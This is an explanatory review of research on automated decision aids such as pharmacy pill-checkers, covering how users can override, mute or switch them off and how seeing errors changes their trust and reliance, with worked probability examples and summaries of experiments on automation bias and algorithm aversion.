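# User control over automated decision aids, and how visible errors change trust and continued use

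## Decision aids, the ways users can control them, and what trust means

An automated decision aid is software that gives advice or warnings to a person who still makes the decision. Medicine has used such aids for decades. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a review of thirty years of research, lists early examples, including programs that check a new prescription against the patient's other drugs, programs that suggest a dose, and alerts that go off when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Newer aids use machine learning to recognise images or to estimate risks, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All these aids make mistakes, and researchers in psychology, engineering and medicine have studied what people do after they notice one. Their findings can help hospitals and pharmacies decide whether to let users switch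 an aid off.

Suppose a pharmacist is checking filled bottles before they go to patients. Her screen shows a photograph of the pills in the bottle beside a reference photograph of the prescribed drug. A pill-checking aid predicts from the first photograph which drug is in the bottle, then compares that drug with the prescribed one on imprint, colour, shape and score line. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes a display of this kind, with a green tick for each match and a red cross for each mismatch. For one bottle, the imprint has a red cross, so the aid's advice is to reject the bottle. She opens it, turns a tablet over and finds the right drug. There is a queue at the counter, and she wants to turn the aid off.

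*Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (Zheng, Rowell and colleagues, 2023) reports on focus groups with eight pharmacists, where ideas included a "right to deactivate the system in case of errors". One participant expected to deactivate the aid if a wrong drug went out, or on noticing that something was wrong. But our pharmacist cannot tell from a single bottle whether switching off the aid would be wise, because that depends on how many misfilled bottles it catches that she would have passed and how many correctly filled ones it stops.

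### Advice and action

Zheng and colleagues presented pharmacists with several ways of working with software that checks bottles, and not all of them involve a decision aid. The software is a decision aid if it assesses a bottle before the pharmacist approves or rejects it, or if it checks the bottle after she has done so and alerts her only when it detects a different drug. Software that verifies bottles by itself and calls in a pharmacist only when its confidence is low is not a decision aid, because for most bottles no person makes a decision or receives advice they could reject.

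The line between aiding a decision and making it is less firm in practice. The pharmacists worried that people would check the pills less rigorously once the software had approved them. Someone who clicks "accept" whenever they see a row of green ticks still formally makes the decision, but the software determines the result.

### Right and wrong advice

A bottle is either correctly or wrongly filled, and the aid either approves or rejects it, so a check has four possible outcomes. The counts below come from the 100 bottles in a simulated checking task in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025).

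| | Aid approves | Aid rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bottle correctly filled** | Correct approval: 60 | False alarm: 16 |
| **Bottle wrongly filled** | Miss: 2 | Correct rejection: 22 |

(Readers who know signal detection theory, the statistics of telling signals from noise, should note that it uses "correct rejection" for the top left cell. Here the term means that the aid rightly rejected a bottle.)

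A false alarm takes up a minute of the pharmacist's time, while a miss can lead to a patient receiving the wrong drug. Designers therefore have good reason to build aids that reject too much rather than too little, and false alarms outnumber misses by eight to one in the table.

The researchers deliberately made misfilled bottles and wrong advice common so that participants would see enough of both. Misfills are rare in a working pharmacy, so a larger share of the aid's rejections there would be false alarms. Zheng and colleagues give a dispensing error rate of around 1.5%. If 15 of 1,000 bottles are misfilled and the aid performs as in the table, it will catch about 14 of them and also reject about 207 correct bottles, so about 94% of its rejections will be false alarms. Even an aid that was right about 98.5% of correct bottles and 98.5% of misfilled ones would reject one correct bottle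 for every misfilled one it rejected. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who gave this field much of its vocabulary, named false alarms as a common cause of people neglecting automation. They blamed designers who set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the problem is.

### Degrees of control

Parasuraman and Riley defined the use of automation as switching it on or off by choice. User control over a decision aid is broader and includes every power the user has over the aid. Most of these powers are much more limited than the power to switch it off.

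The smallest form of control is to override a single recommendation, as when a pharmacist accepts a bottle that the aid has marked with a red cross. Every user of a decision aid must have this power, because an aid whose advice nobody may refuse is in effect making the decision. In one version of the aid that Kim and colleagues (2026) describe, the software displays nothing unless the pharmacist's choice conflicts with its prediction, and then prompts her to confirm or change her choice. An override discards only one piece of advice. If that advice was right, one patient may suffer, but the aid checks the next bottle as before.

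Users can adjust advice that comes as a number. A doctor, for example, can lower a suggested dose for a patient with weak kidneys. The clinician in charge of the case normally has the power to make such changes, and a change for the worse loses some of the aid's accuracy. Users can't adjust an "accept" or "reject" in this way, but they can help set the threshold behind it. The pharmacists in the focus groups wanted a person to review the bottle when the aid's confidence fell below a certain level, but they could not agree on that level.

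With opt-in advice, the aid stays silent until the user asks, so the user controls the timing if whoever set up the software allows it. The drawback is that a pharmacist is most likely to miss a misfill in a bottle she doesn't doubt, which she is also unlikely to ask about.

Muting removes a whole class of warnings, for example all alerts about one mild drug interaction. Depending on the software, either each user or only the people who configure the system can mute warnings. Muting also hides the occasional true warning in the class, and unless the software keeps a log, nobody will know that it would have appeared. But muting is more precise than switching off the whole aid. In *Trust in automation*, a review on which much later work builds, Lee and See (2004) use the term functional specificity for trust in one function of a machine rather than in the whole. Our pharmacist may have learned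 that the aid confuses white round tablets but does well on capsules. If she has only an off switch, she must accept the bad advice on tablets to keep the good advice on capsules.

Users who switch the aid off for themselves lose all of its help, and the value of that help is hard to work out. Unaided people in a simulated checking task caught between 88.2% and 94.2% of wrongly filled prescriptions, according to figures in *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model* (2021). The aid in the table caught 22 of 24, or 92%, which is no better. The two together could still do far better than either alone. If a person misses 10% of misfills and an aid misses 8%, together they would miss less than 1%, provided that their misses were unrelated and the person kept looking just as hard. Their misses are probably related, because in the images that Kim and colleagues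 used in 2026, 93% of the aid's wrong identifications confused drugs of the same colour and shape, and people mix up look-alike pills too. A pharmacist who switches the aid off will let through the misfills that she misses and the aid would have caught, but separate accuracy figures for the pharmacist and the aid do not show how many there are. The risk falls on patients, who do not decide whether the aid is used.

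The institution can switch the aid off for everyone, including the staff who used it well. But a hospital or pharmacy chain can pool records from many users, including errors discovered long after the medicine was dispensed, so it can judge the aid better than any one pharmacist can. It also decides which of the smaller powers its staff have. Managers can use that authority badly. Parasuraman and Riley reserved the word "abuse" for designers and managers who automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance.

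### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the aid will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is following the aid's advice, choosing it, or leaving it on. The definition of trust comes from Lee and See, who call it an attitude because it depends on feeling as well as evidence. In their account, what people see and hear of a machine shapes their beliefs about it, and those beliefs lead to trust. Trust then combines with other factors, such as workload, perceived risk and confidence in one's own skill, to form an intention to use the machine. Whether the person acts on that intention depends on circumstances. For example, someone may intend to use an aid but not have time to start it.

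Trust and reliance can differ because the chain between them has several links. The pharmacist might rate her trust in the aid at 80 out of 100 and still overrule it, because she has the bottle in her hand and trusts her own eyes more. On another day she might rate it at 30 and follow the aid all afternoon because two colleagues are off sick. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may have to rely on a system they do not highly trust. People can also do so by choice. One student interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) knew that AI "hallucinates and makes mistakes" but used it "way more than I probably should", because it offered a way to check answers in private without being judged.

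*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) recommends using rating scales to measure trust, which nobody can observe directly, and observation to measure reliance. A fall in trust ratings after an error therefore doesn't show that people used the aid less. Raees and Papangelis criticise agreement as a measure of reliance because people may agree with an aid that didn't influence them. If the pharmacist would have accepted the bottle anyway, her click after four green ticks doesn't show that she relied on the aid.

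### Disuse and automation bias

People can rely on a decision aid too little or too much. Parasuraman and Riley called the first disuse, meaning that people use an aid less than its accuracy warrants, and the second misuse. Algorithm aversion, the avoidance of an algorithm that outperforms the alternative, is a form of disuse. The best-known form of misuse with decision aids is automation bias. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined that term in 1996 for using a computer's cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking" (quoted in Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001, *A Framework of Automation Use*). *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) explains that automation bias produces errors of commission and errors of omission. A pharmacist makes an error of commission when she passes the wrong tablets because the software showed green ticks. She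 makes an error of omission when the software fails to alert her to a mismatch and she takes no action.

According to Dzindolet and colleagues, a rational user relies on an aid when that increases gains or reduces losses, and ignores it when ignoring it does better. By this test, switching off an aid can be a sensible choice rather than disuse. In the earlier example of 1,000 bottles with 15 misfills, suppose the pharmacist alone catches 90% of the misfills. If her misses and the aid's are unrelated, the aid from the table would catch between one and two misfills that she misses, with roughly 150 false alarms for each one. An aid that correctly classifies 98.5% of both misfilled and correctly filled bottles would raise only about ten. If each false alarm takes a minute to check, turning off the less accurate aid is at least arguable, though less so when the drug is a blood thinner. Turning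 off the more accurate aid would be hard to defend.

Lee and See tied both failures to trust. Overtrust exceeds what the machine can do and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found reports of clinicians accepting incorrect recommendations and of clinicians dismissing alerts. The same person can do both in one shift. After a run of false alarms, a pharmacist may dismiss every red cross and still barely glance at the bottles with green ticks.

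### Errors that nobody sees

An error can change a user's trust only if the user notices it or hears about it. False alarms are easy to notice because the warning prompts the pharmacist to check the bottle, where she finds the right drug. After a miss, the ticks are green and she has little reason to look again. If anyone discovers the mistake, it may be the patient, days later, and she may never hear about it. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical decision aids, describes clinicians' tendency to treat the absence of an alert as active reassurance. Users therefore learn about an aid from a skewed sample of its errors, in which the harmful ones are the hardest to see. Lee and See point out that people may also monitor a machine less often when they trust it highly, so that their trust keeps growing despite occasional faults.

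Sometimes it is unclear, even after careful review, whether a decision aid made an error. If a doctor treats a patient early because of a sepsis warning and the patient stays well, the warning may have been false, or the treatment may have worked.

Experimenters get round the problem by telling participants the correct answer. In the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, pharmacists learned after every bottle whether it had the right drug in it, so they could recognise each miss at once. Pharmacists don't get this feedback at work, so studies of this kind record reactions to misses that would often go unnoticed there.

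The type of control also affects what a user can later learn about the aid. Lee and See describe a loop in which people do not use a machine they distrust, so they see little of what it can do and have no grounds for trusting it more. The effect is strongest for machines that carry out an action, such as running a pump, because an operator who takes over by hand no longer sees how the machine would have performed. But a person can watch advice without following it. A pharmacist who overrides the aid on one bottle will still see its advice on the next, but if she has switched it off and an update then fixes the fault with the imprints, she will not find out from her own screen.

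## How trust should respond to an error, and models of how it does

A pharmacist who leaves the pill-checking aid on can estimate its accuracy by counting its right and wrong answers. Probability theory has a standard method for this, which gives a useful benchmark for how much a single error should lower her trust. The method assumes that the aid is equally likely to be right on every bottle and that she always learns whether it was. Neither assumption quite holds at work, where many misses go unnoticed.

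### Counting right and wrong answers

Before the first bottle, the pharmacist knows nothing about the aid, so she treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians write this starting point as Beta(1,1). The two numbers are running counts of right and wrong answers, each starting at 1, and each new answer adds 1 to the matching count. Her estimate of the aid's accuracy is the count of right answers divided by the sum of both counts.

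If the aid gets the first 99 bottles right, the counts are 100 and 1, and the estimate is 100/101, or 0.990. An error on the next bottle changes the counts to 100 and 2 and lowers the estimate to 100/102, or 0.980. If the error had come after only four right answers, the counts would have gone from 5 and 1 to 5 and 2, and the estimate from 0.833 to 0.714. This drop is about twelve times as large because a new user has so little other evidence.

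Although the estimate falls by only one percentage point, the estimated error rate nearly doubles, from 1% to 2%. The aid would have to get another 100 bottles right to bring the estimate back to 0.990, whereas five would be enough to bring it back to 0.833 after the early error.

Right answers move the estimate much less than errors do. If the hundredth answer had been right, the estimate would have risen only from 0.9901 to 0.9902, about a hundredth of the drop that the error caused. This imbalance appears whenever the estimate is above one half, because the observer then expects a right answer. When people's trust falls more after an error than it rises after a correct answer, psychologists call it negativity bias. An ideal observer shows the same pattern, so reacting more strongly to errors doesn't prove that someone has overreacted, even though the word "bias" suggests a fault in reasoning.

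### A model that gives errors extra weight

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) turns this counting scheme into a model of human trust. Each success adds w_s to the first count, and each failure adds w_f to the second. Trust is the first count's share of the total. The starting counts vary from person to person and stand for earlier experience with automation in general. When they are large, trust changes slowly.

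The model has a long-run level that is easy to derive. Suppose the aid is right with probability p. After n answers it will have been right about p·n times and wrong about (1−p)·n times, so the first count has grown by p·n·w_s and the second by (1−p)·n·w_f. With enough answers the starting counts no longer matter, and n cancels out of the fraction. Trust settles near

p·w_s / (p·w_s + (1−p)·w_f).

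With equal weights this is p, the aid's true accuracy. If a failure weighs five times as much as a success, trust in an aid that is 90% accurate settles near 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, and trust in one that is 98.5% accurate settles near 0.985/(0.985 + 0.075), or 0.93. The factor of five is illustrative and has not been measured, but any extra weight on failures keeps trust below accuracy however long the person uses the aid. In this example, the extra weight also makes trust more sensitive to accuracy, so an 8.5-point improvement in accuracy raises trust by 29 points.

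Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking images for threats, with alerts that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, and most of them gave failures more weight than successes. The model's typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

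The weights vary widely between people. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) ran a similar task with 130 people and a less accurate detector, which was right on 62% to 70% of trials. On average, a failure weighed 2.57 and a success 1.64, a ratio of about 1.6. In the largest group, 91 people, successes weighed slightly more than failures (2.21 against 1.88). For the 25 people the researchers called disbelievers, a failure weighed 6.48 and a success 0.43, about a fifteenth as much. With these group averages and a detector that is 66% accurate, the formula gives a long-run trust of about 0.70 for the largest group and 0.11 for the disbelievers. The ratings of the other 14 participants, the oscillators, swung too widely for the model to predict them well.

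### Continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation

Guo and Yang designed the model around three regularities that earlier experiments had found in moment-to-moment trust ratings. One is continuity, which means that trust at any moment depends strongly on trust the moment before. The model reproduces this because the counts carry over from one answer to the next. Another is stabilisation, which means that trust moves a lot in the early trials and then settles. The model reproduces this because each new answer is a smaller share of a growing total. In the two older models, a late failure moved trust as much as an early one, which Guo and Yang think may be why those models predicted less well.

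Once the counts are large, the model produces negativity bias, in which a failure moves trust more than a success does, only when the first count divided by the second is greater than w_s/w_f. With equal weights, this happens whenever trust is above 0.5, and if failures weigh five times as much as successes, it happens whenever trust is above about 0.17. Failures don't need extra weight to have the larger effect. In the largest group in Chung and Yang's experiment, failures had the smaller weight, but the average starting counts were 232 and 128, so a first failure would lower trust by 0.33 of a percentage point and a first success would raise it by 0.22.

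People sometimes learn more from an AI's right answers than from its errors. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's guesses about which colour of dot was most common, each with a confidence score, and asked them to judge whether each guess was right. The dot counts were equal, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. Li and Steyvers estimated learning rates, the share of the gap between the expected and actual result that a person carries over into their general trust in the AI. With an overconfident AI, the rate was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after right answers. With an underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after right answers. People learned more from the results that corrected the misleading confidence scores. However, the AI was right only half the time in every condition, so these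 rates may not apply to an aid that is rarely wrong.

A counting model also ignores order, so its prediction is the same whether ten failures came last year or this morning. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives some evidence that order matters and raises the possibility of recency bias, in which recent performance counts for more than older performance. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) moves away from counting. It uses data from 51 participants to build a model in which good and bad performance can affect trust by different amounts and the machine communicates with the user only occasionally.

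Users also react to the content of the advice, which a count of past results leaves out, so they can distrust a clearly wrong recommendation before they see the result. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment mostly with nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones before anyone told them which were wrong. Over 21 cases, trust declined in one series and stayed fairly stable in the other.

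### Whether the user was right, and whether it ended well

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) tested whether the same error reduces trust more in some circumstances than in others. Its 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before. An aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time then recommended the left or right picture, and they made a final choice. They learned whether that choice was correct, which let them work out whether the aid had been right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

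| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

Wrong advice lowered trust by two to four times as much as right advice raised it, which is close to what giving errors and successes equal weight would produce. With the 80% accurate aid, the average trust rating after the last trial was 74. An observer who weighted errors and successes equally and estimated the aid's accuracy at 0.74 would move that estimate 2.8 times as far after an error as after a success. The comparison is rough because a trust rating isn't an estimate of accuracy. The final ratings for the three aids were 57, 74 and 82, somewhat below their accuracy, which would fit a modest extra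 weight on errors.

The table also shows what Yang and colleagues call outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. When participants had first chosen correctly and the aid gave wrong advice, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed it and 3.7 if they kept their choice, though the advice was equally wrong in both cases. Part of the difference may arise because participants decided for themselves when to follow the aid, and did so more often when their trust was high and had further to fall. Right advice showed no such effect, since the gap between 1.9 and 1.6 was within the range of chance.

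Yang and colleagues also found a contrast effect, in which people judged the aid against their own performance. Right advice raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong (1.9 against 1.2). Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the first choice had been right (5.0 against 4.2), though that difference was only marginally significant. Yang and colleagues treat both effects as irrational, which seems too harsh for the contrast effect. If trust is a belief that the aid will help, advice that corrects a mistake is better evidence of help than advice that confirms what the user already knew.

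On this evidence, a false alarm that a pharmacist recognises and overrides should reduce her trust in the aid less than bad advice she follows. In a 2025 study, Kim and colleagues tracked the same moment-to-moment changes in pharmacists checking pills.

### The expectation of perfect machines

One explanation for strong reactions to a machine's errors is that people expect machines to be perfect, an expectation researchers call the perfect automation schema. On this account, people know that humans make mistakes and forgive them, but they expect more of a machine, so their trust in it starts higher than their trust in a person and falls further after a failure.

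Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, tested this idea and found nearly the opposite. In three experiments, participants assessed loan applications, simulated X-rays or containers in a chemical plant with advice from an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert. Half of them received one obviously wrong recommendation. Participants trusted the human more in every task. On the X-rays, for example, trust in the human was 83 out of 100, compared with 66 for the AI and 70 for the conventional system. The error clearly lowered trust in the X-ray and chemical plant tasks, but no more for the machines than for the human. Earlier studies that supported the schema had compared machines with human novices, and people may have expected less of a novice. The advice in all three experiments was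 fictional, and Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many participants believed it came from a human or an AI.

Surveys suggest that people want algorithms to be nearly perfect but don't expect them to be. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, asked 3,086 people in Germany about algorithms that assess borrowers, offenders, job applicants and health behaviour. Very few thought such algorithms were perfect, and on average respondents guessed that about one decision in four was wrong. The error rates they would accept were 14 to 21 percentage points lower than the rates they expected. They did not consistently hold algorithms to a stricter standard than human experts.

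*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports that software for grading knee osteoarthritis misclassified the first patient it assessed at a Copenhagen hospital. The team then asked staff in the radiology department what error rate would be acceptable, and the average answers were 6.8% for AI and 11.3% for humans. By the counting method, an error on the first case lowers the estimate of the software's accuracy from 0.5 to 0.33, but the team had more evidence than that, because the software had already been externally validated.

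Trust may fall sharply after errors because of all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works or doesn't, rather than high expectations. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) measured the two separately. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after an aid's errors, while those with high expectations did not. Chung and Yang's disbelievers, who trusted the detector least, also had the lowest expectations of any group.

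Nearly all useful aids fall somewhere between flawless and broken. All-or-none thinking wrongly assumes that an aid must be one or the other. If that were true, a single error would prove the aid broken, no matter how many right answers had come before.

### When one error is a good reason to stop

Whether to keep an aid depends on how much harm occurs with it and without it. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* sets out an expected-value rule for choosing between a person and a machine, based on how often each misses a problem or raises a false alarm, what the mistakes cost, and how common the problem is. For a decision aid, the comparison is between the person alone and the person with the aid. The expected harm per bottle is

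r·m·M + (1−r)·f·F,

where r is the share of bottles that are misfilled, m is the chance that a misfill gets through, and M is the harm it does. The chance that a correct bottle gets held up is f, and F is the cost of the delay. The pharmacist should switch the aid off if this sum is larger with the aid than without it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 bottles, the less accurate aid raised roughly 150 false alarms for each misfill that it caught and the pharmacist would have missed, so the two sums are equal when one missed misfill is about 150 times as bad as one false alarm. At a minute per false alarm, the aid is worth keeping if preventing a misfill is worth more than two and a half hours of her time. But if the green ticks made her stop looking at the bottles the aid approves, she and the aid would together miss about 8% of misfills instead of less than 1%, and the break-even point would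 rise to more than 800 false alarms, or nearly 14 hours.

One more false alarm from an aid that has already raised 200 hardly changes any number in the rule. An error deserves a much stronger response if it suggests that conditions have changed. Guo and Yang's model and the simple count both assume that the machine's ability is constant, but a knocked camera or a bad software update can ruin an aid with an excellent record. Suppose that a working aid errs on 1% of bottles, a broken one errs on half of them, and there is a 1% chance that the aid broke overnight. An error on the first bottle of the morning raises the chance that it is broken from 1% to 34%, because a broken aid is fifty times as likely to err. A second error on the next bottle raises it to 96%. Simple counting would lower the estimated accuracy by only about one point each time.

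An error may also affect a whole class of cases. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, two participants pointed out that an AI's errors could be catastrophic because they are systematic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. If the aid confuses two white round tablets once, it will probably confuse them again in the next bottle, and its record on capsules is weak evidence of how well it identifies these tablets. If only four of its 99 right answers were about tablets like these, the relevant estimate falls from 0.833 to 0.714, rather than from 0.990 to 0.980. This is a reason to stop using the aid for those tablets, but not for capsules.

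The harm from one error can outweigh many small gains. An aid that saves ten seconds a bottle saves about 28 hours over 10,000 bottles, which does not justify one patient's serious bleed. But the bleed is a reason to switch the aid off only if the pharmacist would have caught the mistake without it. Even if she would have missed it anyway, outcome bias will make the bleed seem like a reason.

The hardest number to find is how well the person would have done alone, and they may never learn it from experience. A doctor who decides against a biopsy may not learn for years, if ever, whether the machine was right to recommend one. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2022), in *Is your machine better than you?*, analysed mathematically what someone supervising a machine can learn about it from such high-stakes decisions. They found that under some conditions the supervisor hesitates forever, regularly overruling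 the machine but never ignoring it completely, while under others she may wrongly come to believe that the machine is better than she is.

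## Experiments on seeing a decision aid make mistakes

In laboratory experiments, many people turn down a decision aid even after researchers tell them that it did better than they did alone on the same cases. In several well-known experiments, researchers attributed this to the errors that people saw the aid make, but some of the designs fit that explanation better than others.

### Looking for soldiers

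Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 photographs of the terrain around Fort Sill, a US Army base, for three-quarters of a second each. About half contained one soldier in camouflage. After each photograph, students said whether a soldier was there and how sure they were, then saw the answer from an aid called a contrast detector. At the end, the researchers told some students how many errors the student and the aid had each made. The students could then earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten photographs picked at random, but had to choose whether their own answers or the aid's would count. Of those told that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own.

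In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues (1999), the aid made half as many errors as the student over 200 trials, but 67% of the students still ignored it. Ignoring it cost them little money. For example, if a student had been wrong on 40 photographs and the aid on 20, relying on the aid would have earned the student about one more correct answer in ten, worth 50 cents in coupons.

These results don't show that the aid's mistakes made students reject it, because no group saw a faultless aid. When the researchers asked students in one experiment to justify their choice, 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others felt that they ought to be paid for their own work, and one wrote that this seemed more "fair". A pharmacist deciding whether to leave an aid on has no such reason to reject it. A later experiment also suggests that the errors weren't the only cause. Fewer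 students rejected the aid when feedback showed that it was outperforming them, whether the feedback came after each photograph or at the end.

The results were different when the aid gave its verdict first. Students in that experiment answered wrongly on 27% of the photographs the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right, so they were more likely to follow bad advice than to ignore good advice. This held whether the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), an aid may do more harm than good if it is right less than roughly 70–75% of the time, so students with the aid that was right 60% of the time might have done better without one.

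Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing, since advice can invite automation bias only when it comes before a person's own decision. But the experiments also measured different things. One counted mistakes photograph by photograph, and the other recorded a single choice about whose answers would earn the coupons. The same person could follow an aid's mistakes and still choose to get rid of it. A pharmacist accepting an aid's approvals one after another is in much the same position as the students who saw the advice first, while a pharmacist deciding whether to turn the aid off is closer to those choosing how to be paid.

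In three more studies with the soldier photographs, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested a possible remedy, which was to explain why the aid might err. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After watching it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why errors might occur, for example that a program that looks for contrasts could mistake a shadow for a man. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted". Similarly, a pharmacist who hears that glare on the bottle causes false alarms may forgive a bad aid as readily as a good one. The explanation helps her only if she can use it to identify the bottles on which the aid is likely to be wrong.

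### Five forecasting studies

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which did much to popularize that term, reports five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, participants played a university admissions officer. They read the application details of real MBA students, such as test scores and essay quality, and predicted each student's later success as a percentile of the class. In Studies 3a and 3b, participants predicted where each US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as its population and number of major airports. The algorithm was a statistical model that used the same information.

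In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions:

- **Algorithm:** they saw the model's forecasts and the right answers.
- **Human:** they made their own forecasts and saw the right answers.
- **Both:** they made their own forecasts and saw the model's forecasts and the right answers.
- **Neither:** they skipped this stage.

The stage covered 15 students or 10 states. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay in the next stage of 10 students or one state. In Study 4, people instead watched the forecasts of a stranger, who was a participant from Study 1, and chose between the stranger and the model. In Study 2, everyone saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied how they paid for accuracy.

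The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. Human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model in forecasts about the MBA students and 90–97% more in forecasts of the airline rankings. Of the participants who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, 83% saw the model forecast more accurately. But in all four studies that compared conditions, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

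People who saw both forecasters were less likely to choose the model than people who never saw it perform, by about 40 percentage points in Study 1, 13 in Study 3a, 15 in Study 3b and 24 in Study 4. These are rough estimates from the published test statistics, and they assume that between 30% and 70% of the people compared chose the model. The effect was much smaller in the airline task (Studies 3a and 3b), where the model's advantage was largest. When the researchers counted only participants who had seen the model outperform the human, the difference was not statistically significant in Study 3a but was significant in the other three studies. They ran Study 3b, with 1,036 people, to check the result of Study 3a because earlier, similar studies had given weaker results.

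Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). Each cell below shows average confidence in the model, followed by average confidence in the human.

| Study | Saw neither | Saw human | Saw algorithm | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (MBA, self)** | 3.04 / 2.70 | 3.17 / 2.47 | 2.49 / 2.60 | 2.63 / 2.66 |
| **3a (airline, self)** | 3.40 / 2.85 | 3.57 / 2.90 | 3.34 / 3.07 | 3.29 / 3.03 |
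| **3b (airline, self)** | 3.75 / 2.92 | 3.61 / 2.78 | 3.34 / 2.83 | 3.36 / 2.90 |
| **4 (MBA, stranger)** | 3.30 / 3.11 | 3.28 / 2.79 | 2.86 / 3.01 | 2.87 / 2.97 |

In all four studies, seeing the model perform lowered participants' confidence in it. Seeing the human perform clearly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, where the human was someone other than the participant. People seem to have been more forgiving of their own errors than of a stranger's, a difference unrelated to the use of a model.

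Confidence only partly explains the choices. In the airline studies, people who had watched the model still rated it above themselves on average. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Self-confidence also mattered in Study 2. When the researchers paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the right answer, rather than within 5, participants were more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often, although their confidence in the model was about the same.

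### Preferring the algorithm before seeing it work

The two left-hand columns of the table show that, in every study, people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human. The term "algorithm aversion" does not reflect this result. Logg and colleagues (2019) found the same tendency and called it algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, lay people moved their estimates further towards advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Those participants had no record of the algorithm's accuracy, so the finding is compatible with people losing confidence once they see its errors.

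Two meta-analyses from 2025 show that reactions to AI depend heavily on the situation. One pooled 440 effect sizes and found that people responded to AI less favourably than to humans by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average (d = −0.21). The other covered 163 studies and found that people preferred AI where they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. The pooled studies compare reactions to AI with reactions to people, whether or not anyone has seen a mistake, so neither result measures the effect of an error. But together they make it hard to argue that an error merely brings out a strong general dislike of algorithms.

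### Whether the errors caused the aversion

Dietvorst and colleagues accurately describe people as seeing the model "perform, and therefore err". Their design compares people who saw a whole series of forecasts with people who saw none, so it cannot isolate the effect of a single error. No group watched a model that was always right, so the design also can't fully separate the effect of seeing errors from the effect of watching the model at all.

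The model also made frequent errors. In Study 1, participants would be paid for forecasts within 5 percentiles of the right answer, and the model met that target only about 18% of the time. A typical participant in the algorithm condition would have seen it miss on about 12 of 15 students. The participants' own forecasts met the target about 14% of the time.

Much of the lost confidence looks like a correction when compared with these figures. Participants who had seen neither forecaster guessed that the model would hit the target 47% of the time. Those who had watched only the model guessed 28%, which was still too high but much closer. Guesses about their own forecasts fell less, from 37% among those who had seen neither forecaster to 27% among those who had seen only their own results. Experience removed nearly two-thirds of the overestimate for the model but only about two-fifths of the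 overestimate for themselves, so their main mistake was learning too little from their own failures.

A different measure in Study 3b points the other way. The model was off by about 4.3 ranks on average. People who had seen neither forecaster guessed 5.1, while those who had seen both guessed 6.5, so experience made people underestimate the model more. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes this as common with imperfect aids. Participants who had seen both forecasters correctly estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks. They knew the model was better but were still less willing to bet on it than people who had never seen it work.

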